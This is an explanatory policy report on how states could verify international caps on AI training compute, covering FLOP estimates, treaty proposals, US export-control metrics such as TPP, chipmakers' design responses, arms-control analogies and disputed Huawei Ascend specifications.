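# Verifying limits on AI training compute when the parties dispute what the hardware can do

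## Training compute limits and the hardware they depend on

A training compute limit is a cap on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such caps to slow or stop development of the most powerful AI systems. Before training, a developer can estimate how many operations it will take, but nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. Large training runs also need many specialised, expensive chips. As of early December 2026, no such international cap is in force.

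If states agreed to limit AI training compute, each would want evidence that the others were complying. That evidence depends on how many chips a country has, how fast they are and how well they work together. The parties may disagree on any of these points, and the verifier (the party or body that checks compliance) would then have to work from disputed figures.

### Training, inference and AI chips

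A modern AI model consists of parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, software feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large body of data. Inference is the use of the finished model. For example, when someone types a question, the chips compute an answer without changing the parameters.

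The line between training and inference is not always clear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. This includes later fine-tuning. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many trial answers (inference) and software then adjusts the parameters according to how good the answers were.

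Both activities consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. An AI accelerator is a chip built for that arithmetic, and it performs many multiplications and additions at once. The usual reference for computing capacity is Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. One H100-equivalent is that much capacity, whichever chips provide it.

A chip's speed depends on its number format, meaning how many bits it uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. An H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. Developers can do much of a training run in 8-bit arithmetic if they control the rounding errors, so a quoted speed is of little use without its number format.

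Memory holds the parameters close to the arithmetic units. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, enough for 40 billion parameters at two bytes each. Training a model needs several times more memory than inference, because the software also stores intermediate results and a pending correction for each parameter. Memory speed matters as well as size, because the arithmetic units sit idle when data arrives too slowly.

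The largest models do not fit on one chip, and a single chip would take far too long to train them. Developers therefore split the work over thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging partial results and parameter updates. The interconnect carries this traffic over links that are very fast inside a server and usually slower between servers. If the links are poor, even thousands of fast chips can train a large model only slowly by ordinary methods.

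### Turning chips into a count of operations

A simple product connects the hardware to the cap:

**training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. Memory and interconnect enter the formula here, together with the quality of the software. Take one H100 at 40% utilisation for a year of about 31.6 million seconds, with 16-bit numbers:

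1 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP

Sixteen such chips would perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so they would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest training-run cap discussed below.

The estimated training time depends a good deal on the assumed arithmetic precision and utilisation. Scher and colleagues write that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, the same chips would take 18 days. The one-week figure fits 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which they also assume in their estimates of training cost. Under those assumptions, the time needed to perform 10^24 FLOP falls from five years to two.

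A cap on training compute needs a rule for counting operations in different number formats. Scher and colleagues would count either the 16-bit equivalent of the work or the raw number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation then counts as a full operation, so a developer cannot halve the declared total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

### The caps in current proposals

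*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four focus on verification methods and do not specify a cap. The other four give numbers: the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025); *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025); and Aguirre's plan for preventing human-level general AI, in Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep The Future Human* (2025). In the table, a "regulated" level is one above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring. The conversions into H100s assume 16-bit numbers and peak speed.

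| Proposal | Training run: prohibited above | Training run: regulated above | Installed speed: prohibited above | Installed speed: regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
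| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The strict caps on a training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, about 80 H100s could reach the lower cap in a year, while the higher one would take about 80,000. Scher and colleagues chose the low end because they want a margin against improvements in training methods and doubt that anyone knows at what scale the danger begins. Existing models already exceed their cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by their count between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Their separate limit on post-training covers further training of existing models. Many of these are already public, so states could not stop people from using them but might still stop large modifications.

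Checking a cap on a training run takes a record of what the chips did, because the run's operations accumulate over months. An inspector could in principle check a cap on installed speed in one visit, since speed is a property of the equipment. Dividing the run cap by the speed cap gives the time a cluster of the largest permitted size would need to complete a prohibited run. At 40% utilisation, that time is about eight years under the figures of Miotti and colleagues. Under Aguirre's it is nine and a half months, which is too short for the speed cap alone to prevent such a run.

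### The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues drafted treaty articles, with numbers they describe as best guesses for negotiators to revise. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation, and want to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), for decades if necessary. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The two countries would make up its first Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate verification and propose changes to the technical rules.

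A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would report it beforehand, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. To make these rules enforceable, each country would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and monitor how declared chips are used. Other articles restrict research into better training methods, since these get more capability from the same number of operations. Members would respond to states outside the coalition with export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a dangerous project.

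The plan keeps existing AI chips so that people can go on using current models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would let a country move fast if it decided to break the agreement openly, whereas it might need a decade if the chips and their supply chain had been dismantled. They also accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that governments currently lack the will to sign.

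Each Council member could veto decisions of the Technical Body, so if the United States and China disagreed about what a new chip can do, a sound technical finding would not by itself change the rule. In an emergency, the Body's Director-General could lower a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments are far from such an agreement. In late September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' texts. The White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese State Council uses "AI" throughout.

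Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the dialogue could most practically begin with incident reports, uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups. He expects wider cooperation to stay difficult because AI safety is closely tied to competition over chips and computing power.

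That competition sharpened on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the new rules break understandings between the two presidents (The Straits Times, *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). Under a compute cap, the two governments would be expected to let each other's inspectors examine the equipment they are fighting over.

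AI companies have gone further than governments in proposing limits, but most of these are not limits on compute. In an essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common ceilings based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he named no initial value (summarised in The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). Anthropic said on 30 November that it would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). The voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies concerns auditors, board committees and internal controls. The timetable its signatories discussed on 3 December contains no compute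 cap either (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

Limits of these other kinds would still require hardware checks. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction on the inputs to AI research needs a verified account of computing power, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on machines that nobody monitors effectively. He proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check these reports.

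### Four disputes about the hardware

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits, and they argue that numbers prevent disputes over the meaning of words. A number settles the wording, but the parties can still dispute measurements. With AI chips, they can disagree about which features matter, what value a feature has, whether a restricted feature is absent, and whether it will still matter after training methods change.

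Even people who favour a cap disagree about which hardware features it should cover. Scher and colleagues use operations per second as their main measure and consider memory important but secondary. Yet they would also limit memory on unmonitored clusters, to stop a developer from spreading a prohibited run over many small sites. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five would restrict the bandwidth or delay of the links between chips, and only two would restrict the rate of operations or the number format. National interest will also affect the choice. A country with slow chips and excellent links has reason to want a limit on chip speed, and its rival will probably prefer a limit on links.

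If the parties agree to use speed, they still need a figure for each chip, and a manufacturer can quote several accurate ones, depending on the number format and on whether the figure assumes that the chip skips zeros in the data. The problem is worse when a verifier has little experience with the chip. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips still available to it while it tried to build its own, so American inspectors might face a growing stock of Chinese designs that they had never tested. If a chip runs twice as fast as its declared speed, every estimate of how much training a cluster could have done will be half the true amount.

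Some proposals rely on chips that are supposed to lack a capability needed for training. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years in the training of new frontier models, during which factories would make only "inference-only" chips. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such a chip runs existing models well but restricts certain operations that training requires. A verifier would have to establish that the restriction is real and lasting. A manufacturer can leave a function out of the circuit, or build it in and disable it in software, and the two chips may behave alike in an ordinary test. If the owner can easily restore a disabled function, the chip has latent capacity, which is computing power that is physically present but missing from the chip's declaration.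 Holliday says that the chips "would not be practically useful" for training, which is a matter of degree, so the parties could also disagree about where practical use begins.

A hardware feature may also become less important while the agreement is in force. Limits on the links between chips are based on the assumption that training needs constant, heavy traffic, which is weakened by low-communication training, in which groups of chips exchange updates only rarely. Caps on operations can also become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a run of about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, a year's work for a single H100, would achieve what 10^24 FLOP achieves now. The estimate is an average over past progress, which can be uneven. According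 to the same research, the transformer design behind today's language models gave a 7.2-fold saving by itself. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold has to come down over time to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities, and that hidden facilities become harder to find as it does. Inspecting today's chips cannot settle this dispute, because it concerns methods that nobody has yet invented.

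## Choosing which chip features count towards a limit

The choice of chip feature can change which of two computing systems counts as larger, and each government would know before talks began which comparison it preferred. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the sizes of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which both use fast links to join many AI chips. Huawei's system has 5.3 times as many chips (384 to 72), 3.6 times as much memory, and 1.4 times the speed at 16 bits. But Nvidia's chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. If they train at 8 bits while Huawei's stay at 16, the Nvidia system is 1.4 times as fast.

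To cap capacity, negotiators need a rule for assigning each chip a number. They have to choose a feature and specify how to count it, such as which number format to use and whether to include switched-off circuits. It should also be possible to sum the numbers across a cluster, because the cap applies to the whole cluster.

### The candidate measures

The simplest measure is peak speed at 16 bits, which is also the basis of the H100-equivalent. It shows how fast a chip can do the multiplications that make up most of training, and it can be added up across chips. It leaves out memory, links between chips, and the faster arithmetic possible in shorter number formats. A chip with good 8-bit support can therefore do about twice as much work as this measure indicates, which benefits its owner.

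US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which takes the number format into account:

**TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length**

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. The speed used is for ordinary data, without the gain that some chips get from skipping zeros. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the result is the same.

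TPP lets negotiators compare chips that use different number formats, but it hides the advantage of shorter formats. Two chips that are equally fast at 16 bits have the same TPP even if one doubles its speed at 8 bits and the other cannot use 8-bit numbers. The first chip is up to twice as useful to a developer who can train at 8 bits. Scher and colleagues propose a rule for training runs that counts every 8-bit operation as a full one, which would reveal this difference.

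Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the area made with modern transistors. It indicates how advanced the manufacturing is. A density threshold also catches small chips that each fall under a TPP limit but that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Densities cannot be added across chips, so negotiators could use density to decide which chips to count but would need another measure for the total. A country that makes large chips with older equipment would benefit from a density threshold, because its chips have a low density even when they are fast.

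Memory size determines how large a model a group of chips can hold, but it doesn't indicate how quickly they would train it. A memory limit would benefit owners of fast chips with little memory, such as Google's TPU v6e with 32 gigabytes (GB), and disadvantage Huawei, whose chips have a lot of memory for their speed.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory. It matters most when a model generates text, because the chip rereads the parameters for each new token. Reinforcement learning generates a lot of text, so bandwidth affects training too. Bandwidth matters less in the first, longest stage of training, because the software processes many examples together and uses each parameter many times per read.

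Interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, indicates how well a cluster can work as one machine. Faster interconnect doesn't make a slow chip calculate faster, and measuring chips by interconnect speed favors countries whose chips are fast but poorly connected.

The last two measures are easy to confuse, because some chips reach memory through the same links that connect them to other chips. A US export rule of January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) requires all traffic between a chip and its memory to be counted in one of the two figures, wherever the memory is located. However, the interconnect figure leaves out traffic between chips in the same package, so a manufacturer that puts two processors in one package does not have to report the link between them.

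### Nine groups of chips with the same speed

Holding one feature constant shows most clearly how much the choice matters. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its registration threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, or 15,840 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Rahman, who works at the same institute, put together groups of chips that come as close to this threshold as possible without crossing it. The table lists his figures in order of memory. The last column is his price per chip multiplied by the number of chips, excluding servers and cabling.

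| Group of chips | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | 8-bit floating-point speed | Memory (GB) | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Nvidia A100 | 15,600 | no support | 4,000 | $350,000 |
| 26 Huawei Ascend 910C | 15,600 | no support | 3,328 | $676,000 |
| 34 Google TPU v5p | 15,606 | no support | 3,230 | $680,000 |
| 49 Huawei Ascend 910B | 15,680 | no support | 3,136 | $784,000 |
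| 16 Nvidia GH200 | 15,840 | 31,680 | 2,304 | $448,000 |
| 57 Google TPU v4 | 15,675 | no support | 1,824 | $684,000 |
| 16 Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | 31,680 | 1,280 | $400,000 |
| 80 Google TPU v5e | 15,760 | no support | 1,280 | $480,000 |
| 17 Google TPU v6e | 15,606 | 31,210 | 544 | $425,000 |

The nine groups' 16-bit speeds are within 2% of each other, and their TPP is equally close. Their memory ranges from 544 GB for the TPU v6e group to 4,000 GB for the A100 group, which is also the cheapest because the A100 is an older chip. If the agreement counted raw operations in the fastest floating-point format, the H100, GH200 and TPU v6e groups would count double and exceed the limit, while the A100 group would stay below it. The TPU v6e group is nearly the fastest at 8 bits.

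Because the groups differ in memory, they also differ in the size of model each can train by itself. In Rahman's simulations, the 50 A100s hold a model of 250 billion parameters and the 16 H100s one of 91 billion. This is 16 bytes per parameter for the A100s and 14 for the H100s, which use 8-bit numbers for part of the work. At 14 bytes, the 17 TPU v6e chips could hold about 39 billion parameters. Larger models have to be divided between several groups, which slows training. A limit on speed alone therefore lets some owners train models about six times as large as others can without dividing them.

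More memory does not always mean more usable capacity. All nine groups could hold a model of 30 billion parameters, so the A100s' extra memory would add little when training it, while the three groups with 8-bit support could finish in about half the time. A measure that ranks the groups correctly for one training run can therefore misrank them for another, and a verifier does not know in advance which run a cheating party would choose.

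The gap on the market can be wider than the table shows. By Nvidia's specifications, the H20, a chip it designed for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has 96 GB of memory. An owner could have 107 of them and stay below the same limit, with more than 10,000 GB of memory in total.

### How US export controls changed their criteria

Export controls have defined computing capacity in legal terms for decades, and negotiators can learn from the disputes over those definitions. For ordinary computers, the United States used to use "composite theoretical performance", which combined the speeds of a machine's processors and corrected for the length of the numbers and the way the processors exchanged data. In 2006 it switched to "adjusted peak performance". This measure counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and multiplies the peak speed by 0.9 for vector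 processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for others. The new formula is easier to calculate, but it is of little use for AI chips, which do most of their calculations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

The controls on AI chips began in October 2022 and have changed repeatedly since. The next table shows the Nvidia chips involved in those changes. The specifications are those Nvidia published, and TPP and density are calculated from them.

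| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 80 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 80 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 80 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule. It required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip had links of 600 GB per second or more and its speed multiplied by bit length (later called TPP) was 4,800 or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800 and then the H800, which kept the full arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had links of 400 GB per second. Nvidia could legally sell these chips in China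 because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions.

In October 2023 the Bureau replaced the link criterion with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. This ended sales of the A800 and H800. Exporters also had to notify the Bureau before selling chips below these thresholds if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

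The H20 stayed outside all of these limits, with a TPP 32 points below 2,400 and a density under 3.2. It had 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but more and faster memory and equally fast links. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200. That is roughly right for arithmetic, but the gap is much smaller for generating text, because the H20 has 83% of the H200's memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 and for any chip with equal memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. This restored link speed as a criterion, eighteen months after the Bureau had removed it.

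A few months earlier, in December 2024, the Bureau had added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory mounted beside an AI chip's arithmetic circuits, to the control list as a separate product (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). This control limits what a foreign manufacturer can build, but it does not set how much a finished chip's memory should count towards its capacity.

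The January 2026 rule relaxed the terms for exporting the H200 to China. The Bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence, but it now considers applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second, and the exporter meets conditions on supply, security and testing. The Federal Register text names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD's specifications give the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900, so the Bureau seems to have set the TPP limit just above an existing product. Exporters must also report interconnect bandwidth, the memory mounted with the chip, and power consumption at full speed, but the rule does not limit these. A chip could have far more memory or much faster links than the H200 and still qualify.

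The rule of 16 November 2026 shifted the limit from single chips to the capacity that a customer can use. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is required to send chips to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The Bureau aims to keep those companies from training advanced models on rented chips, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)).

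The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch calculation that the threshold equals about 750 H100s or 750 H200s. In a year at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, either set would perform about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the cap of 10^25 that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. The number is the same for both chips because the measure omits memory. The 750 H100s have 60,000 GB of memory, and the 750 H200s have about 106,000 GB. A customer could instead rent 2,400 A100s, with 192,000 GB. The new rule also does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

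Nvidia designed at least three chips to meet the US export criteria in force at the time, and each time it cut back the feature that the rule counted and kept or improved others. Parties to a compute cap would have the same incentive, and the gaps they exploited would be harder to close. The United States could rewrite its own export controls within a year, but changing a treaty would require the consent of the country whose chips had benefited from the gap.

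Export controls also differ from a cap in purpose, because they are meant to keep capacity from a rival, while a cap has to measure both sides by the same standard. Tang and Tran find that even the American aim is unsettled, since the controls might be meant to limit Chinese capability, to slow its growth or only to shape the conditions under which it develops. Some changes in the criteria may reflect changes in that aim rather than better measurement. Negotiators will have the same difficulty choosing between memory, speed and bandwidth if they have not agreed whether they want to prevent large models, fast training or large-scale use.

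### Using several criteria at once

If each measure leaves a gap on its own, the parties can combine several. The effect depends on whether the rule covers hardware that exceeds all the thresholds or any one of them. The 2022 controls covered chips that were both fast and well connected, so Nvidia only had to reduce one of the two. Executive Order 14110, a US order in force from 2023 to January 2025, worked the same way for clusters. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cloud providers had to report a cluster if it exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had networking above 100 gigabits per second. Rahman gives the networking threshold as 300 gigabits per second, both for the order and for the proposed rule that was to implement it. A cluster of any speed did not have to be reported if its network was slow enough. If the order had covered clusters that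 exceeded either threshold, an operator would have had to stay below both to avoid reporting.

Rahman proposes that the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues require registration of any cluster that exceeds either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 GB. He estimates that a developer training a prohibited model on unregistered clusters would then need about five times as many clusters to reach the same quality, and that training a 10^25 FLOP model would cost about 50% more. This would make violations more expensive and easier to notice, but still possible.

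The second limit, on memory, would restrict some chips more than others. An owner of H100s could still keep 16 unregistered chips, because Rahman based the memory limit on that chip. An owner of Ascend 910Cs could keep 10, with a combined speed of about 6 H100s, while the speed limit alone would allow 26. For A100s, the number would drop from 50 to 16, with a combined speed of about 5 H100s. China could fairly object that a rule presented as neutral lets Nvidia's H100s reach the full permitted speed but holds Huawei's chips to less than half of it. Raising the memory limit, to 3,328 GB for example, would remove that objection, but it would let through most of the memory-rich clusters the limit is meant to catch.

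Rahman expects little burden on others, since research workstations and a standard server with eight H100s (640 GB) stay well below the limit. In the same passage he writes that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would have to register, but the limit he proposes is 1,280 GB, about a third of that. His argument is weaker for newer hardware. Nine GH200s would exceed the limit, and so would a single server with eight of AMD's MI325X chips, which has 2,048 GB by AMD's specifications but a speed of only about 10.6 H100-equivalents. Hospitals and companies that buy such servers to run existing models would have to register them. The limit also covers only high-bandwidth memory, so computers for film rendering, which use a cheaper kind, do not count. A manufacturer could exploit that exception by fitting AI chips with the cheaper memory, at some loss of speed.

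A single index that gives each feature a weight would avoid sharp cut-offs. Composite theoretical performance was one such index. But whether doubling the memory should count as much as doubling the speed depends on the model and the training method, so each party could find a defensible formula that favoured its own chips.

### Counting each chip at its highest plausible capacity

The parties could also agree to count each chip at the highest speed it might reach until its owner shows that the true figure is lower. They would use the speed in its fastest number format and assume that every circuit that might work does. This would protect the verifier if a chip turned out to be faster than expected, and remove the incentive to give vague or understated specifications.

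US controls already contain a presumption of this type. A contract manufacturer may receive a design for an advanced chip without knowing what the customer will use it for. Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has set out how manufacturers must resolve that doubt. The rule presumes that certain advanced logic chips belong to the most restricted class of AI chips. It offered three ways to overcome that presumption, based on approved or authorised designers and approved packaging companies (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)). The November 2026 rule narrowed the options for designers in some countries, according to Morrison Foerster. This approach puts the burden of proof on the companies that know the chip, as a verifier would want.

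This protection would burden owners of ordinary hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,300, a third of an H100's. Forty-eight of these cards have about the same total TPP as 16 H100s, but they would achieve much less in a training run because each has only 24 GB of memory and no fast link to the others. When the United States introduced the TPP limit of 4,800 in 2023, the card fell under the controls, and Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China. A cap would affect an animation studio with fifty gaming computers in a similar way. An exemption for products not sold for data centres would help the studio, but it depends on how a company markets a chip, which an inspector cannot measure.

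Counting chips as faster than they are also reduces the computing power a country can use under a cap on its total. Suppose a country has 10,000 chips that are as slow as declared, and the rule counts them at twice their speed because nobody can rule out a faster mode. The country then loses an allowance equal to the computing power of 10,000 of its chips. It can recover that allowance only by opening the design to foreign experts or submitting samples to a laboratory, and a government that regards its chip designs as military secrets may prefer to accept the loss.

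### Counting by type

Arms control has dealt with a comparable problem by counting types of weapon. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to limit missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. Satellite images showed the silos but not the warheads inside. The SALT II treaty of 1979 therefore used a type rule: once a country had flight-tested a missile type with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if it carried only one. A similar rule applied to launchers. At two Soviet bases, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like silos for multiple-warhead ones, and the Soviet negotiators eventually agreed to count them all as multiple-warhead silos. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, though both countries said for some years that they would observe its limits.

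Applied to chips, the rule would give every version of a design the capacity of the fastest version anyone has demonstrated. The A800 would have counted as an A100 and the H800 as an H100, so Nvidia would have gained nothing by slowing their links. Inspectors would need to identify the design and look up its capacity. They would no longer have to establish whether a manufacturer had removed a function or only switched it off, which is the hardest question about latent capacity.

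Counting by type produces a large overcount when the slower version of a chip is permanently slower. The H20 has the same basic design as the H100, with much of the arithmetic circuitry disabled. A type rule would count 100 H20s as 100 H100s, although their combined speed at 16 bits is that of 15 H100s. Chipmakers routinely sell chips with a few faulty sections as cheaper models, and a type rule would make these unattractive to anyone near a limit. Some designs are also used for both gaming and data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card shares its silicon with the L40S, a data-centre product, so a strict rule would put millions of gaming cards on the same list as AI chips.

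The comparison with missiles is also weaker because chip tests are easier to hide. Each superpower could watch the other's flight tests from a distance, so both knew when a missile type had shown a new ability. A company can test a faster mode of a chip in a closed room. The verifier would have to find that mode through its own tests or in the manufacturer's records, and until then the number listed for the chip would be too low.

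The parties also need to define "type". If it meant the product name, a manufacturer could rename a chip to avoid the number assigned to it. Defining it by the silicon design is stricter, but engineers often revise designs, so the parties would have to decide how large a revision makes a new type. The silicon design also leaves out the memory mounted beside it. The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic circuits but different memory, so they could share one entry for speed but would need two for memory.

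These approaches work better together. A list of chip types could give two figures for each design, its speed in the fastest format and its memory. Both would default to the highest plausible values, with lower ones for versions that had passed an agreed examination. Gaming cards without fast links could have a separate category with a higher limit. The procedure for lowering a figure would be the weak point, because the vetoes in the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the United States or China keep the other's new chips at the default indefinitely and so shrink its rival's permitted capacity.

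## Measuring a chip whose performance is disputed

Suppose the United States and China agree to count 16-bit operations per second. China declares that a new accelerator performs 320 trillion, but American officials suspect it is faster. They can read what the manufacturer has published, ask for a test run, take part in a test on chips they have picked, or examine the chip itself. Each option requires more openness from the owner than the one before. A test run gives a lower bound on the chip's speed and a physical examination gives an upper bound, so the verifier can narrow the range but may never get a single figure.

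### Published specifications

Even the published speed of a well-known chip can be uncertain. Huawei's Ascend 910B appears in several recent engineering papers, including *AscendFHE* (2026), on encrypted computing, and *AscSpMM* (2026) and *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026), both on software for matrix arithmetic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has also compiled figures from technical documents. The last column of the table applies the draft treaty's threshold of 15,840 trillion operations per second (16 H100s).

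| Source | Version of the 910B | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Chips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AscendFHE* | 910B3 | 295 | 53 |
| *AscSpMM* | 910B3 | 313 | 50 |
| Rahman | not specified | 320 | 49 |
| *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication* | 24 cores | 376 | 42 |
| CSET | fastest version | 400 | 39 |

Part of this spread is real, because Huawei sells the chip with different numbers of working cores. CSET calculates peak speed by multiplying the number of active cores by the clock speed and by the 8,704 operations each core performs per clock cycle. At 1.8 gigahertz, 20 cores give 313 trillion operations per second and 24 cores give 376 trillion.

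The two figures for the 910B3 probably differ because only one includes the vector units, which are slower than the matrix units and handle other arithmetic. At the same clock speed and core count, 295 trillion operations per second works out to about 8,192 operations per core per cycle, which would fit a count of the matrix units alone. CSET found that Huawei itself counted only matrix units for the first Ascend 910 but both kinds for the 910B. CSET estimates that this change accounts for 20 of the 80 trillion operations per second by which the 910B exceeds the 910.

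Manufacturers' documents also contain errors and revisions. CSET believes the clock speed listed for the 910B3 is a mistake, because it does not produce the listed performance. Early documents for another chip, the 910C1, listed 50 cores, and later ones listed 24. The documents do not show whether Huawei disabled the other 26 or never made the larger chip.

Estimates can seem more certain as they pass from one publication to the next. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) notes that Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the 910B, and relies on what it calls a CSET teardown. CSET, however, describes reviewing technical documents, including those for more than 20 server products, so a verifier who treated the resulting figure as a physical measurement would trust it too much.

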